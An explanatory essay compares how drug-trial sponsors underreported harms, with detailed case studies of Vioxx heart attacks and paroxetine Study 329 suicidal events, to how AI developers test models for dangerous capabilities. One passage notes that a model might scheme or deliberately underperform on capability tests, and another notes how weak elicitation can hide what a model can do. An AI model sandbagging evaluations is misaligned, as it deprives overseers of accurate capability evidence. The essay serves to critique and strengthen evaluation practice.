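# Underreported Harms in Company-Sponsored Drug Trials, and What They Suggest About AI Developers' Tests for Dangerous Capabilities

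## How drug trials count harms and AI developers test for dangerous capabilities

A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show regulators that the drug works and that its harms are tolerable. Most of the evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign participants at random to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo. The company usually pays for these trials. ICH, the council through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules, calls the company or body responsible for starting, managing and financing a trial the sponsor. Developers of the most capable AI models are now in a similar position. They test whether a new model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card.

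In both settings, the organization that runs the test usually benefits from finding nothing. A drug may lose its licence or its market if a trial reveals a heart risk, and a model found to have a dangerous capability may need costly safeguards or a later release. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early proposal for such tests, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause a model's training.

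A drug's sponsor wants a trial to show that the drug works, and regulators and journals have built their rules to prevent false positive results. The sponsor has to name the main outcome in advance, and the difference between the groups has to be larger than chance would easily produce. Sloppy work on this question mostly hurts the sponsor, because vague measurements and small numbers of patients obscure a real benefit. The same flaws also obscure a real harm, which helps the sponsor. An AI developer has both incentives within its own test programme. It gains from a high score on a programming benchmark, so it has every reason to give the model good tools and many attempts. On a test of weapons knowledge it gains from a low score, which it will get if it makes only a half-hearted attempt to find out what the model can do.

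An incentive does not prove bias, and a company that misses a serious harm may later face lawsuits and lose trust. Still, readers of a negative finding (a result reported as showing no harm or no dangerous capability) have reason to ask how hard the company looked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, already draws the parallel with medicine. It cites the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), the best-known case of a sponsor obscuring a drug's harms, and recommends clinical medicine's reporting guidelines as an example for AI developers. However, a model can gain abilities from the tools around it, whereas a drug stays the same molecule after approval.

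### From an adverse event to a published number

ICH defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant who has received the trial drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes a lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Harms are the adverse consequences of the treatment itself. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, acknowledges that the difference is hard to establish for a single patient. A headache, for example, may come from the drug or may have happened anyway. Randomized trials address this problem by comparing groups. If drowsiness is clearly more common on the drug than on placebo, the drug is the likely cause. But the comparison can use only events that reach the final tables, and an event has to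 get through several steps first.

Suppose a woman in a trial becomes drowsy in the third week. The sponsor made the first relevant decision before she joined, when it wrote the protocol, which sets out how the trial will run and who may enrol. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) points out that trials often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other treatments. Some of those people may be the ones a drug would harm most. Some sponsors also add a run-in period, a phase before randomization that screens out people who tolerate the drug badly or do not take it. If she had become drowsy and left during that phase, the trial's main results would not have included her.

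Ascertainment is the term for how a trial finds events. It is active when staff put the same question or test to every participant at set times, and passive when they wait for complaints. Passive ascertainment can miss events because, for example, a woman who blames her drowsiness on a bad mattress may never mention it. The sponsor chooses the method, because ICH requires it to specify in the protocol which data staff will collect and how. Staff can also miss an event by looking at the wrong time. Junqueira and colleagues give the example of heparin, a blood thinner that can set off a clotting disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. One trial looked for the disorder on days 1 to 5 after surgery, which was too early for it to develop, and a later systematic review excluded that trial.

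Journal readers often cannot tell how a trial collected adverse events. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examined 184 drug trials that four leading medical journals published in 2015 and 2016. In 62% the report mentioned some passive collection of events, and the other 38% gave no collection method. Only 29% of all reports described the questions, diaries or other prompts that staff used. Since these journals employ statistical reviewers, reporting in other journals is probably worse.

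If the woman does complain, the investigator, usually the doctor responsible for the trial at her clinic, records the event. ICH requires investigators to report nearly all serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately, with a judgement on whether the drug was the cause. Drowsiness is seldom serious, so whether the investigator reports it to the sponsor depends on the protocol. The sponsor may not change what the investigator entered without a justification, the investigator's prior agreement and a record of the change. People who feel bad may also quit the trial. Phillips and colleagues found 146 reports that gave figures on withdrawals. Only 51 of them stated whether adverse events were the reason, and 12 named the events.

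Next, someone, usually on the sponsor's side, codes the investigator's words into standard terms so that a computer can count them. The usual dictionary is MedDRA, which codes "drowsiness", "lethargy" and "sedation" as "somnolence" (Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li, 2021, *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*). This keeps one effect from being split across many labels, but analysts can also merge too much. Junqueira and colleagues warn that a broad grouping can hide migraines among headaches, or bleeding among bruises. Of the trial reports that Phillips and colleagues reviewed, 62% did not name a coding dictionary.

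In a company trial, the sponsor's statisticians normally then turn the codes into counts. Most trials count people with at least one event, so a participant who dozed off once counts the same as one who was drowsy for six months. Of the reports, 84% did not give the number of events.

Publication is the last step and probably the most selective. The sponsor writes a clinical study report, a long and detailed account of the trial, for regulators. It may also post summary results in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Doctors mostly read the journal article, where authors choose which events to report. In 89% of the trials in the Phillips review, they reported only some of the events they had collected. About a quarter used a frequency cut-off, for example reporting only events that occurred in more than a given percentage of participants. Under a 5% cut-off, the article would omit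 drowsiness that affected 4.9% of the drug group, even if nobody on placebo had it. Authors often choose such cut-offs after the fact, according to Junqueira and colleagues, who advise against using any. Lack of space explains some omissions, but not all. Qureshi and colleagues quote an anonymous researcher whose data had shown more harm on the active treatment, and who said "we ditched it because we weren't expecting it". Some of the omitted events are serious. Junqueira and colleagues cite a finding that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides.

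### Why most trials are too small for harms

Even when researchers find and publish every event in a trial, the trial may be unable to show a harm. The table uses invented numbers for a drug that relieves a symptom and doubles the risk of a heart attack.

| Outcome and size of trial | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom relief, 1,000 people per group | 500 | 400 | 1.25 | 1.13 to 1.38 | over 99% |
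| Heart attack, 1,000 people per group | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.60 to 6.6 | about 20% |
| Heart attack, 10,000 people per group | 80 | 40 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.9 | about 95% |

The risk ratio is the risk of an event in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the risk. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Power is the probability that a study produces a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the true effect is the size stated in the row.

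In the smaller trial the drug doubles heart attacks, but the confidence interval includes 1 (no effect), so the sponsor could truthfully report that it found no significant increase. The interval also includes a sixfold increase, so the data are far from showing that the drug is harmless. A trial of this size would miss the doubling about four times in five.

Real reports contain the same mistake. Phillips and colleagues describe a trial of clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug, that analysed 171 people. Adverse events affected 16.7% of the clopidogrel group and 21.8% of the placebo group, and the article concluded that there was no significant increase. With so few people, the test had a 13% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and the confidence interval ran from 17 percentage points fewer events on clopidogrel to 6.6 points more. Almost half of the 184 reports included significance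 tests of this kind on adverse events.

Sponsors choose a trial's size to detect the benefit, because that is what they have to prove. ICH requires a protocol to justify the number of participants, including the power of the trial, and the calculation normally concerns the main outcome, which is rarely a harm. In the invented example, about 400 people per group would give 80% power to detect the symptom relief. The same power for the heart attacks would take almost 6,000 per group, which would add years of work and cost far more, for evidence that could only hurt the product. Harms are also inherently harder to test, because a trial has one or two main benefits, known beforehand, and an open-ended list of possible harms. Testing every one of them would produce false alarms by chance, and the standard statistical correction for that would make real harms still harder to establish. Staff therefore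 record harms as a by-product of a trial designed to measure something else. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guide to reporting trials, accepts that randomized trials cannot detect differences in uncommon or rare harms. Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, judge that the analysis of harms has barely changed in a decade.

### The steps of a dangerous capability test

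A dangerous capability test also involves a series of choices, and the developer makes most of them unless it brings in outsiders. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine kinds of capability to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to build new AI systems. They wanted outside researchers and auditors to test models too, but thought nothing could replace the developer's own tests, because the developer's staff know the model best and have the most access to it.

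The developer starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and with what help from AI. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 that tries to make a dangerous pathogen but lacks the laboratory skill to do it. A developer who accepts this account can test the model with questions about failed virology experiments. If the real obstacle is something else, such as getting materials, the test measures the wrong thing. The developer can instead measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it, but that requires a trial with human participants.

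Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, so a low score may reflect these safeguards and reveal little about what the model could do if someone got past them. Outside testers can find it hard to tell the difference. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, covered twelve models and reports silent filtering by the companies that host them, at rates from 0 to 78.6%. It lists this as its most serious limitation. A developer can avoid the problem by testing a version without safeguards and reporting the test.

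Elicitation means the prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. It corresponds to ascertainment in a drug trial. A model that fails a question once, with a careless prompt and no search tool, may answer it on the tenth try with a better prompt and tools, and someone determined to misuse the model would keep trying.

Scoring a test requires choosing how many questions to ask, in what format, and whether experts or another AI model will grade the answers. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI converted a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change is defensible, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Someone also has to set the threshold score at which the developer will start to worry. If that threshold is chosen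 after the results are in, it can be fitted to them, much like a 5% cut-off for adverse events.

Finally, the developer writes its conclusion in the model report, often on an aggressive commercial schedule, as McCaslin and colleagues observe. Outside evaluators help only if they are free to disagree with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on the outcome.

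### What it means to rule out a capability

A developer that rules out a capability claims with high confidence that its model does not have it to a worrying degree. That is a stronger claim than having looked and not found it. Similarly, to show that a drug does not double the risk of heart attacks, it is not enough to find no significant increase; the whole confidence interval for the relative risk has to lie below 2. AI developers usually argue that a model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to manage a harder task. In a worked example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer declares in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science undergraduates score 60% and picking an answer from a list is easier than guiding real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that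 the model has that ability, and calls for more testing.

The argument is sound if the test is easier than the dangerous task, draws on the same skills, and measured the model's best performance. Each of these conditions can fail. McCaslin and colleagues concede that about 30% of the questions in their own example cover techniques that most misuse would not need. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises a deeper objection.

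In 2026, its reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to work covertly against the people in charge of it. They objected, among other things, that the tests observe behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim concerns the absence of an ability inside the model. They added that the company had not ruled out the possibility that the model was underperforming on purpose, which no drug trial has to consider. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that tests at the time were generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

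## Rofecoxib (Vioxx): heart attacks missing from a published trial report

Rofecoxib is a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Like ibuprofen and naproxen, it is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug. Most of these drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's protection, so long-term users of the older drugs often develop ulcers and some die of bleeding. Because rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, Merck expected it to cause fewer ulcers and paid for a large trial, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), to prove it.

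*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results of a trial in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took rofecoxib, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and the rest took a standard dose of naproxen. There was no placebo group. Over a median of nine months, 56 people on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event, so the risk on rofecoxib was roughly half that on naproxen.

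VIGOR was therefore designed to measure a harm that Merck expected to be less common with its own drug than with naproxen. The researchers defined the stomach events in detail and planned an analysis of them. They also thought patients on naproxen might have fewer heart attacks and strokes, because it makes blood less likely to clot, and they had independent committees review such events. However, the design included no separate analysis of heart attacks and strokes. Merck was collecting data on them for a later study that would combine several trials.

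Heart attacks affected 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. The article gave both percentages, even in its abstract, but it calculated the risk ratios for stomach events and heart attacks in opposite directions. For stomach events, the authors divided the risk on rofecoxib by the risk on naproxen and got 0.5. For heart attacks, they divided the naproxen risk by the rofecoxib risk and got 0.2. Both figures are below 1, so both look like a reduction in risk. In *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021), a highly critical history, Berman argues that the inversion obscured the size of the problem. A careful reader could still have inverted the ratio and seen that heart attacks were four or five times as common on rofecoxib.

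### The three heart attacks after the cut-off

The count of heart attacks was also incomplete. Merck stopped counting heart events a month before it stopped counting stomach events, according to CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's authors, remembered the gap as "two weeks or so" in an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). During that gap, three more people taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, and nobody taking naproxen did.

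The omission became a public dispute in December 2005, after lawyers suing Merck had obtained an internal memorandum. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers about the article, which their journal had published. They recalculated the risk with and without the three omitted heart attacks. Since the two groups had almost identical follow-up, the risk ratio can be calculated from the number of heart attacks in each group. It is 17/4, or 4.25, without the three omitted heart attacks and 20/4, or 5.0, with them.

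| Patients | Heart attacks up to the cut-off, rofecoxib v naproxen | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Heart attacks with the three added | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 v 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20 v 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Should have been taking aspirin | 8 v 0 | no upper limit (from 1.65) | 8 v 0 | no upper limit (from 1.66) |
| Everyone else | 9 v 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12 v 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

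The three events made little difference to the overall result. The excess was statistically significant with or without them, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The article's inverted ratio would still have rounded to 0.2, as 4/20 instead of 4/17. The heart attack rate on rofecoxib was also similar before and after the cut-off, at 0.73 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one person followed for one year). Schnitzer argued that four times the risk and five times the risk are essentially the same, and he was right on this narrow point.

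The omission mattered more for a reassuring claim about who was at risk. Bombardier and colleagues reported that 4% of participants had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for low-dose aspirin, but were not taking it. This group had 38% of the heart attacks. They reported no significant difference between the drugs among the other participants, so a doctor could conclude that rofecoxib was safe for patients with healthy hearts. All three missing heart attacks occurred among those other participants. Curfman told HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data* that these heart attacks changed the conclusion that only high-risk people were in danger.

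The editors' figures only partly support him. With the three events included, the confidence interval for the lower-risk patients still contains 1, so the authors could have called the difference non-significant on the full count too. But the published count had never shown that these patients were safe, because it was based on 13 heart attacks and was compatible with a tenfold increase.

A more important omission was the total number of events caused by blood clots. The article gave separate figures for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and those for strokes and cardiovascular deaths were equal in both groups. According to CMAJ, the internal memorandum, dated July 2000, listed 47 clot-related events on rofecoxib and 20 on naproxen. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) later examined Merck's submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and calculated a risk ratio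 of 2.38 for such events, with a confidence interval of 1.39 to 4.00.

The total also allows a rough comparison of benefit and harm. Sixteen people on rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen had the most dangerous stomach events (perforations, obstructions and severe bleeds). The rofecoxib group therefore had 21 fewer of these events and 27 more clotting events. The journal's editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that the article should have given stomach and heart events roughly equal space. That seems reasonable given these numbers, even though the trial was designed to study the stomach.

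The editors also found on a computer disk that someone had deleted heart data from the manuscript two days before submission. Schnitzer replied that the deleted table had been empty. That is hard to reconcile with what Curfman told HealthDay, that a Merck editor had removed the numbers of heart attacks and deaths.

### A cut-off set in advance

Merck's defence was that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date it had set beforehand. Bombardier and ten other authors who did not work for Merck took the same position in 2006. They refused to correct the article and said the extra events would not have changed the risk calculations appreciably. Setting a cut-off date in advance is sound in principle, because a sponsor that chooses the date after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its drug look best.

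However, the cut-off date for heart events was not part of the original plan. Bombardier told CMAJ that an independent safety board noticed a trend in these events weeks before the trial ended. She said Merck then chose an earlier cut-off for them so that the reviewing committees could finish their work on time. The academic authors were satisfied that Merck had made this choice before the three heart attacks occurred. Schnitzer attributed the date to the safety board. On either account, the date was set late in the trial, after the board had seen warning signs. If it was set before the three heart attacks, it was not chosen to exclude them, but the trial still counted the outcome that favoured Merck's drug for longer than the one that did not. The journal's editors called this "untenable" when they reaffirmed their concern in 2006.

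A cut-off also applies only to the main analysis, so authors can still add a sentence about later events. Curfman and colleagues showed that at least two of the authors knew of the three heart attacks by July 5, 2000, two weeks or more before they submitted the first of two revisions and four and a half months before publication. According to Schnitzer, the authors outside Merck did not hear of the heart attacks until six months after the article appeared. If so, most of the article's authors did not have data that the sponsor had.

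Merck disclosed the three events to the FDA in 2000 and presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, as it pointed out in a statement to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* (2005). It also included them in press releases, the updated prescribing information and material for doctors to whom it gave the article. The article itself still left them out five years after the FDA was told. The journal's editors admitted that they had known of the events since 2001, but said they had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. James Wright, a Canadian critic of the drug, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted in 2001. He was an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx cases, but his criticism seems fair. The journal also had a financial interest in the article. Berman cites a newspaper report that it sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck,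 for at least $697,000.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Bombardier and colleagues presented the difference in heart attacks as a reduction among patients taking naproxen, and did not discuss the possibility that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. Their explanation had some basis in biology. COX-1 helps platelets clump together and form blood clots. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by blocking COX-1, and naproxen also blocks it, but rofecoxib does not.

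The opposite explanation was also biologically plausible. COX-2 is the body's main source of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots, so a drug that blocks COX-2 but leaves COX-1 alone could make clots more likely. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. The answer made no difference to a patient choosing between the two drugs. An FDA reviewer, whom Berman quotes, wrote that no placebo-controlled trial had shown that naproxen protects the heart, and that naproxen was the better choice for heart safety either way.

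If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks on the published count, and four-fifths on the full one. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) combined 11 observational studies of naproxen users and found a risk ratio of 0.86, meaning that naproxen users had 14% fewer heart attacks. If that estimate is right, correcting for naproxen's protection would reduce VIGOR's ratio only from 5.0 to about 4.3. Observational studies can mislead, since people who take naproxen may differ from those who do not. But the studies that Merck had funded found more protection than the others, so the average may well overstate naproxen's effect.

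Merck's other trials gave it a better argument. At the FDA's public meeting in 2001, one of its scientists said that the risk on rofecoxib was similar to that on placebo. If so, most of the difference in VIGOR had to come from naproxen or from chance. Steven Nissen, a heart specialist on the FDA's panel and later a co-author of Mukherjee's analysis, also thought the data suggested that naproxen gave some protection. Settling the question required a long placebo-controlled trial with enough heart attacks to compare.

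### APPROVe and the first 18 months

Merck was already running such a trial for another purpose. APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) tested whether three years of rofecoxib, at half the VIGOR dose, would stop bowel growths from returning. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the results for 2,586 people. Confirmed clotting events affected 46 people on rofecoxib in 3,059 patient-years (1.50 per 100 patient-years) and 26 on placebo in 3,327 patient-years (0.78 per 100), a risk ratio of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck ended the trial about two months early, on the advice of its safety board and steering committee, and withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. An estimated 80 million people had taken it by then.

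Naproxen could not explain this result, because the trial assigned the comparison group placebo instead. The rofecoxib group had 21 heart attacks and the placebo group had 9, and the rate was about two and a half times as high on rofecoxib. That is well below the ratio of 5 in VIGOR. The higher dose in VIGOR, chance and some protection by naproxen may all have contributed to the difference.

Bresalier and colleagues added that the extra risk "became apparent" only after 18 months. This claim could reassure people who had taken rofecoxib for a few months and help Merck defend against lawsuits from them. It came from an analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the results.

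| Period in APPROVe | Events on rofecoxib (rate per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (rate per 100 patient-years) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

The claim is doubtful because most of the change in the risk ratio came from the placebo group. Between the two periods, the event rate rose by less than a third on rofecoxib but fell by two-thirds on placebo, where only six people had an event in the later period. There is no obvious reason for the placebo rate to fall that much, so chance probably played a large part. The confidence interval for the first 18 months also includes a doubling of risk, which is what the trial found overall.

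The journal published a correction in June 2006. NEJM Clinician (2006) reported that the article had misstated which test the authors used to check whether the risk changed over time. The journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe. The authors had also reported an earlier warning sign. Heart failure and related fluid on the lungs became more common on rofecoxib after about five months, with 17 cases against 4 by the end. The trial's blinded committees had not reviewed these cases, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than for the clotting events.

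### Events after patients stop the drug

APPROVe used on-treatment counting, which includes an event only if it occurred while the participant was taking the tablets or within 14 days of the last dose. The alternative, intention-to-treat counting, includes all events that occur during the trial's follow-up, whether or not the participant is still taking the drug, and counts them in the group to which the participant was randomly assigned.

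On-treatment counting is meant to exclude events that probably have another cause, such as a heart attack a year after the last tablet, because including many of them can obscure a real effect. But people often stop a drug because it is making them ill. In APPROVe, 32% of the rofecoxib group stopped treatment early, compared with 25% on placebo. High blood pressure was the stated reason for 25 people on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo. If one of those 25 people had a heart attack three weeks after stopping, the published count would not include it, although the drug may well have contributed. Bresalier and colleagues were still following participants for a further year when they published.

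Merck's trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss show how much the choice of counting method can matter. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) studied the trials using internal documents disclosed in the lawsuits. In April 2001, Merck's own staff combined two placebo-controlled trials and counted deaths by intention to treat. They found 34 deaths among 1,069 people on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, a threefold difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. In the safety report it sent to the FDA that July, Merck used on-treatment counting and reported 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. Those counts give a risk ratio of about 1.7, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.95 to 3.1, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

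The counting method cannot account for the whole change. Deaths on placebo rose from 12 to 17, and a narrower count of the same data could only have lowered them, so the two analyses must also have covered different data. The FDA could also see from the July figures that more people had died on rofecoxib, but according to Psaty and Kronmal, it did not receive the analysis that showed the difference most clearly in time. These figures cover deaths from all causes, not just heart attacks, but Madigan and colleagues (2012) argued that the Alzheimer's trials under-reported cardiovascular events too.

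### What pooled data could have shown

Most rofecoxib trials recorded too few heart attacks to be informative on their own. Jüni and colleagues combined the results of 18 trials into one estimate and asked what it would have shown if someone had updated it each year. Merck sponsored all the trials, which enrolled people with arthritis or back pain, and the researchers took heart data from FDA files where they could. By the end of 2000, these trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. The risk ratio was 2.30, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.33. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. The risk ratio was similar in trials shorter than six months (2.33) and in longer ones (2.17). This is further evidence against the 18-month claim, though the confidence interval for the short trials was wide.

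Their conclusion depends heavily on comparisons with naproxen. More than half of the patients in the 18 trials were in VIGOR or ADVANTAGE, which both compared rofecoxib with naproxen. ADVANTAGE lasted 12 weeks and enrolled 5,586 people with osteoarthritis. When Jüni and colleagues separated the trials by comparison drug, the risk ratio was 2.93 against naproxen and 1.04 against placebo. This difference could easily be due to chance, as they pointed out, but the placebo trials had so few heart attacks that their result was compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction to a tripling of risk. In 2000, the pooled trials gave strong reason for concern and for a proper placebo-controlled heart trial, but they had not ruled out the naproxen explanation.

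Merck also had its own pooled analyses. Bresalier and colleagues, five of whom were Merck employees, cited one of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients, which found no significant increase in risk against placebo or against painkillers other than naproxen. An update that included Alzheimer's trials found no excess either. Jüni and colleagues suspected that these analyses had diluted the effect by combining heart attacks with strokes and other outcomes that rofecoxib may affect less. In their own data, the risk ratio was 2.24 for heart attacks, 1.55 for a combined measure and 1.02 for strokes. The ratio for heart attacks was also much higher in trials where an outside committee had checked the events (3.88) than in the others (0.79).

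Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only placebo-controlled trials, including those in Alzheimer's disease, using data that became available through the lawsuits. They counted deaths and clotting events together. By June 2001 the risk was 35% higher on rofecoxib, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 1.00. By April 2002 the risk was 39% higher, and the interval ran from 1.07 to 1.80. On this evidence, Merck could have seen a risk against placebo more than two years before it withdrew the drug, though it was smaller than Jüni and colleagues had estimated.

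Merck's defenders objected to the critics as well as to their numbers. A published reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a *BMJ* article that Ross also co-wrote, accused its authors of repeating opinions that plaintiffs' lawyers paid them to give. The reply added that they had failed to mention that Merck publicly presented the late VIGOR events in 2001. Work for one side in a lawsuit is a good reason to check an analysis carefully, but in this case it also gave outsiders access to much of the data.

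Even a complete count of the trial data would have understated the number of people harmed, because most of the trials had excluded patients with heart disease. Jüni and colleagues compared trial participants with middle-aged and older people in Tennessee's public insurance programme, where more than 40% of rofecoxib users had a history of cardiovascular disease. The risk of a heart attack was eight times as high in the Tennessee group. If rofecoxib raised that risk by the same proportion in both populations, one year of treatment would cause one extra heart attack for every 556 people like those in the trials, and one for every 70 people like those in Tennessee.

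## Paroxetine Study 329: how suicidal events were coded

The journal article on VIGOR left out the trial's last three heart attacks. The article on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, did include suicidal events, but mostly as "emotional lability", which normally means rapid changes of mood. Paroxetine is an SSRI, the most widely used class of antidepressants. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, sold it as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain. The FDA had approved it only for adults, and the company paid for Study 329 to test it in adolescents with depression.

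*Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) reported the results of Study 329. Twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 and randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo for eight weeks. Staff recorded adverse events at each weekly visit.

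The trial excluded adolescents who had a definite plan to kill themselves or had ever attempted suicide by overdose. Those who enrolled were still at some risk, because depression itself can lead to suicidal thoughts. The comparison with placebo could show whether paroxetine added to that risk, but only if the trial coded suicidal events as suicidal.

### From a doctor's words to a coded term

Suppose a doctor writes that a boy "took a handful of painkillers after a row at home and said he wanted to die". These words go into the case report form, the trial's record for each participant. A coder then replaces them with a dictionary term, and readers of the journal article see only a count of that term. Readers will know roughly what happened if the coder chooses "overdose", but they may imagine a boy who cried easily if the coder chooses "emotional lability".

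The protocol for Study 329 did not name a dictionary for coding adverse events. SmithKline Beecham used its own, ADECS, adapted from an older FDA list of terms called COSTART. Under ADECS, suicidal thoughts and gestures were coded as "emotional lability", a term that could also cover ordinary mood swings.

In MedDRA, the later standard, the coder matches the doctor's words to one of tens of thousands of detailed entries. Each entry belongs to a "preferred term", the level that most trial tables use, and preferred terms belong to broader groups such as psychiatric disorders. MedDRA has many preferred terms for suicidal events. *Disproportionality evaluation of adverse effects and suicide/self-injury risk factors associated with vortioxetine*, a study of another antidepressant, used 14 of them, including suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), suicide attempt, intentional self-injury, intentional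 overdose and deliberate poisoning.

MedDRA's detailed terms make it harder to disguise an overdose as a mood swing, but they also spread similar events over many lines of a table. MedDRA therefore includes standardized queries, which are lists of terms that an analyst can count together. *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments* used the narrow version of the query for suicide and self-injury, which then had 11 terms, and a separate 22-term query for depression. MedDRA's maintainers revise the terms and queries twice a year, so a count can change with the version even if the patients' records stay the same.

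### The account in the 2001 article

Keller and colleagues concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. According to the abstract, 9.7% of participants on paroxetine and 6.9% of those on placebo stopped treatment because of adverse effects. The abstract did not mention suicidal events or the number of serious adverse events. Those figures were in the body of the article, some in a table of effects that occurred in at least 5% of any group and others in the text.

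| Participants with the event, as Keller and colleagues reported it | Paroxetine (93 people) | Imipramine (95 people) | Placebo (87 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional lability, all cases | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Emotional lability, serious cases | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hostility, all cases | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Serious psychiatric events of any kind | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Serious adverse events of any kind | 11 | 5 | 2 |

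The paper explained "emotional lability" only in its text, which gave "suicidal ideation/gestures" in brackets for the five serious cases on paroxetine. The table did not explain the term, so a doctor who read only the abstract and the table would not have learned that anyone had become suicidal. Even a careful reader could not tell what had happened to the sixth patient on paroxetine, or to the two on imipramine whose cases were not serious. The other serious psychiatric events on paroxetine included two cases of worsening depression and two of aggression or disturbed behaviour. Seven of the 11 people with serious events on paroxetine went to hospital.

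Keller and colleagues reported the imbalance in serious events and repeated it in their discussion. They argued, however, that the cause was uncertain, because the investigators had attributed only four of the 18 serious events to the treatment. In the paroxetine group, the investigators attributed one headache to the drug, which began as the patient was tapering off the tablets, and none of the ten psychiatric events.

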